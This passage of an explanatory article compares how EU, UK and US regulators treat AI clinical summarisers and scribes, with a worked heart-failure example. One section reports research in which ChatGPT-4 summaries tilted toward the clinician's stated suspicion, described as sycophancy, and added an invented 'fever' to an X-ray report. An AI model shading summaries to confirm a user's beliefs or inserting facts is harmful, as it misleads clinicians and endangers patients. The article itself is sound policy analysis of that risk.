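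The Commission treats the parts of a product as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision, so providers can't avoid the rules by splitting the product up. A preparatory function keeps its exemption only if it is separable from the high-risk system and doesn't "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence an individual case. An interview summariser like the Home Office's, which ministers describe as a navigation aid, might not meet that condition in an EU country, where Annex III lists tools that assist in examining asylum claims.

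None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them with an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for duties on AI in regulated products.

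The classification guidelines are also still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. Even that version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### United Kingdom: what does the manufacturer say it is for?

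Until this summer, health authorities in England treated summarising more strictly than the FDA did. NHS England, which runs the health service there, keeps a registry of suppliers of AI scribes, which it calls ambient voice technology. To be included, suppliers had to register their products as at least Class I medical devices, the lowest risk class. *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, by the law firm Bristows, describes NHS England as in effect treating every such product as a device. Many suppliers apparently disagreed, or didn't advertise their products as devices. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports a search that found 118 AI scribes on sale to UK clinicians in November 2025, only nine of which explicitly claimed Class I status.

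The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, took a different position on 29 July 2026. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) classes software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, which the agency judges from the instructions, labels and advertising. Summarising a consultation for a clinician to review is an administrative task, so a scribe that does nothing else is not a device. A scribe that also drafts a discharge letter using the patient's record is not a device either, as long as it isn't meant to derive new information. A product that suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests without a clinician's approval, is a device.

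Two of the MHRA's nine examples have the same function, summarising a conversation between a clinician and a patient. Only one is a medical device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", while the other maker presents its product as help with documentation.

However, a maker can't rely on a disclaimer to escape regulation. In another example, a product offers "generated insights" that include suggested diagnoses. The MHRA counts it as a device even though it carries a warning that it doesn't replace traditional diagnosis.

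The MHRA and the FDA now treat plain summaries similarly, but they still differ on suggested diagnoses. American law exempts software whose recommendations a professional can review. The MHRA's test has no equivalent exemption, so software intended for diagnosis is a device even if a clinician approves every suggestion. The MHRA comes close to the American reasoning in one example, noting that the clinician may see little or none of the reasoning behind a suggested diagnosis, but it doesn't say whether showing all of it would change the result.

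A medical device's risk class determines how much scrutiny it gets. Devices in class IIa and above need certification from an independent body. The MHRA puts a scribe in class IIa if the scribe estimates the probability of a disease and its maker intends clinicians to rely on that estimate when they choose a treatment.

Hospitals and their staff are mainly responsible for catching errors in products that aren't medical devices. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed jointly with the MHRA, NHS England tells hospital boards that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving the output, and that boards should consider automation bias and train staff. NHS clinical safety standards apply to digital products whether or not they are devices. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to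 ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions.

The same guidance could discourage software from pointing out what a doctor has missed. Under it, suppliers, especially of products that aren't registered devices, should reduce the risk of users instructing the software to suggest diagnoses or "identify missing consultation components". Yet a prompt that the doctor hasn't asked about allergies could prevent a harmful omission. The MHRA allows reminders about missing data in structured records, but a cautious company may leave out prompts like the allergy one to stay clear of the device rules.

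Doctors' groups have criticised the change. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that scribes can influence care because they judge what is important enough to include, and that regulators may end up treating similar products differently because of their marketing. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* also reports a worry that some tools discard sounds they treat as unimportant before transcribing the recording. A fact could then be missing from both the transcript and the summary, so a clinician who compared the two wouldn't find the gap. According to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), England's health safety investigators opened an investigation as the new guidance appeared.

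### Goodman's case that summaries escape oversight

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan set out the main argument against exempting summarisers in *JAMA* in January 2024. They argued that a patient record can have many accurate summaries. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) quotes them as saying that differences in length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions".

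EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports that when Goodman gave ChatGPT-4 the same discharge documents and prompt several times, the summaries differed in which conditions they listed and which parts of the history they emphasised. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also changed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia.

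Goodman and her colleagues call this second problem sycophancy. McDonald (2024), in *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations*, quotes their warning that such summaries could emphasise facts that fit "clinicians' preexisting suspicions". A doctor who typed in a suspicion of pneumonia would then see it confirmed, partly because the summary emphasised facts that fit it.

In one case, a chest X-ray report gave the reasons for the scan as chills and a dry cough, and an AI summary added "fever". That word completes the typical picture of pneumonia and could lead a doctor to a diagnosis they wouldn't otherwise have made. Checking the summary against the report would expose this hallucination. Misleading emphasis is harder for regulators to address, since every sentence in the summary may be true.

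They argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance gave developers an "unintentional 'roadmap'" for avoiding regulation. Software that writes general prose, rather than a specific prediction or a numerical risk, doesn't clearly qualify as a device. They called for standards that go beyond accuracy and for clinical tests before summarisers become widely available. They also wanted the FDA to say that some prompts, such as a request to summarise a patient's history relevant to the risk of heart failure, turn a summariser into a device. The 2026 guidance doesn't mention prompts or language models.

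The examples show that summaries vary, but not how much the variation matters. Goodman's sample of documents was small, and no doctor used the summaries to make a decision. She says it is well documented that how information is organised and framed can change clinical decisions, but that clinical studies are needed to measure how varied summaries affect patient care.

### What regulators and developers reply

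Developers and their allies reply that regulation also has downsides for patients. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the US Senate's health committee, said the FDA's 2022 rules went beyond the law and inhibited new tools. Bristows says uncertainty about the rules delayed the adoption of AI in the NHS. In HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026), the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, says the new guidance is meant to remove ambiguity. NHS England expects scribes to free clinicians' time for extra appointments and so help reduce waiting times.

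The earlier drug example shows the trade-off in delaying a tool for review. A summariser that omitted 20% of contraindications was worth 460 units per 1,000 patients compared with no tool. Suppose a regulator holds it back for a year, and the review halves the omission rate to 10%. The tool is then worth 705 units, a gain of 245. Patients as a group are better off only if clinicians use the improved version for about 1.9 years or more. If the review found nothing to fix, patients would lose a year of benefit and gain nothing. But if the tool omitted half of all contraindications and clinicians trusted it anyway, it would do more harm than good, and every month of delay would help patients.

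The answer therefore depends on how often a summariser leaves out something important, and a regulator that exempts summarisers is less likely to find out. Stricter oversight wouldn't have to delay the tools by a year, since regulators could require companies to measure and publish omission rates while hospitals use the tools.

Regulators also rely on clinicians' independent review. The FDA makes it a condition of the exemption, and NHS England and the MHRA assign it to users. This safeguard is stronger for a scribe than for a chart summariser, because the clinician using a scribe was present at the consultation. It is weaker for anyone who reads the note later. In the one direct test of AI-drafted messages, physicians missed most of the planted omissions.

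### One chart summariser under three sets of rules

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that condenses a patient's record into a paragraph before each appointment. One patient has been breathless, has swollen ankles and has a high result on a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The summary ends with "possible heart failure". The legal result depends partly on where those words came from:

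- **Copied.** A GP wrote "?heart failure" in March, and the tool repeats it.
- **Inferred.** Nobody has suggested heart failure, and the tool works it out from the symptoms and the blood test.
- **Urgent.** The same tool runs in an emergency department and writes "possible heart attack" after combining a report on a heart trace with the latest blood results.

| Version | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
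|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Probably not a device | Not a device, unless the maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Unsettled |
| Inferred | Depends on the alternatives it lists and the reasons it shows | Device | Probably a device and high-risk AI |
| Urgent | Device | Device | Probably a device and high-risk AI |

In the United States, the inferred version has to meet the third and fourth criteria. Software that names only heart failure would normally fail the third, because kidney disease can also cause breathlessness and swollen ankles. The FDA would overlook that only if the alternatives were highly improbable. A version that listed both conditions and showed which findings pointed to each could avoid regulation altogether. The urgent version closely matches one of the FDA's examples of a device, software that uses heart trace reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be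 having a heart attack.

In Great Britain, software that suggests a diagnosis has a medical purpose, even if it lists several possible diagnoses. The MHRA wrote its examples for products that listen to consultations, but the same legal definition covers other software. A product that infers a diagnosis would be in class IIa if it supplied decisive information for making that diagnosis.

In the EU, ordinary hospital summaries aren't on the Annex III list, so the exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't apply. Whether the AI is high-risk depends instead on the medical device rules, which put software in class IIa or higher if it provides information that clinicians use for diagnostic or treatment decisions. Class IIa requires an independent assessment, which makes the AI high-risk under the AI Act. Because this rule covers information, it could apply to a plain summary too, provided the summariser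 counts as a medical device. Bristows says the EU hasn't settled whether scribes do. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, so the same product could have a different status in Belfast than in Liverpool.

A diagnosis copied from the patient's record is likely to get the least scrutiny, but it isn't obviously the safest. If the tool leaves out the question mark the GP put after it, a colleague may read an old guess as an established diagnosis. A tool that infers a diagnosis can at least show its reasons, and in the United States its developer has an incentive to make it do so.

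### Regulating by how people use the output

An alternative is to regulate a tool by what users do with its output. The Royal College of Physicians comes closest to proposing this when it objects to sorting products by their marketing instead of how they function in practice. Goodman and her colleagues' idea about prompts follows the same logic, since a summary written to assess the risk of heart failure is meant to inform one decision. Under this rule, a regulator might ask whether users usually open the source, how much time they have and whether the summary is for a particular decision.

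The approach would be hard to enforce. Developers need to know the rules before they sell a product, and they can't control whether a hurried doctor reads the record. The same program could count as a device in the emergency department but not in a clinic, and its status could change as staff came to trust it. Companies might also avoid studying how people use their products, in case the findings brought those products under regulation.

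The FDA treats software differently if its maker intends it for urgent decisions, because users then have less time to check its output. The European Commission considers whether a tool's outputs materially influence an individual case. The MHRA expects makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect the product to do.

The MHRA already treats a company's claim that its scribe guides diagnosis as evidence of a medical purpose. A regulator could do the same when a company advertises a summariser as a way for doctors to avoid reading the chart, because the company is telling doctors to use the summary instead of the source. The regulator could make that judgement before anyone uses the product.
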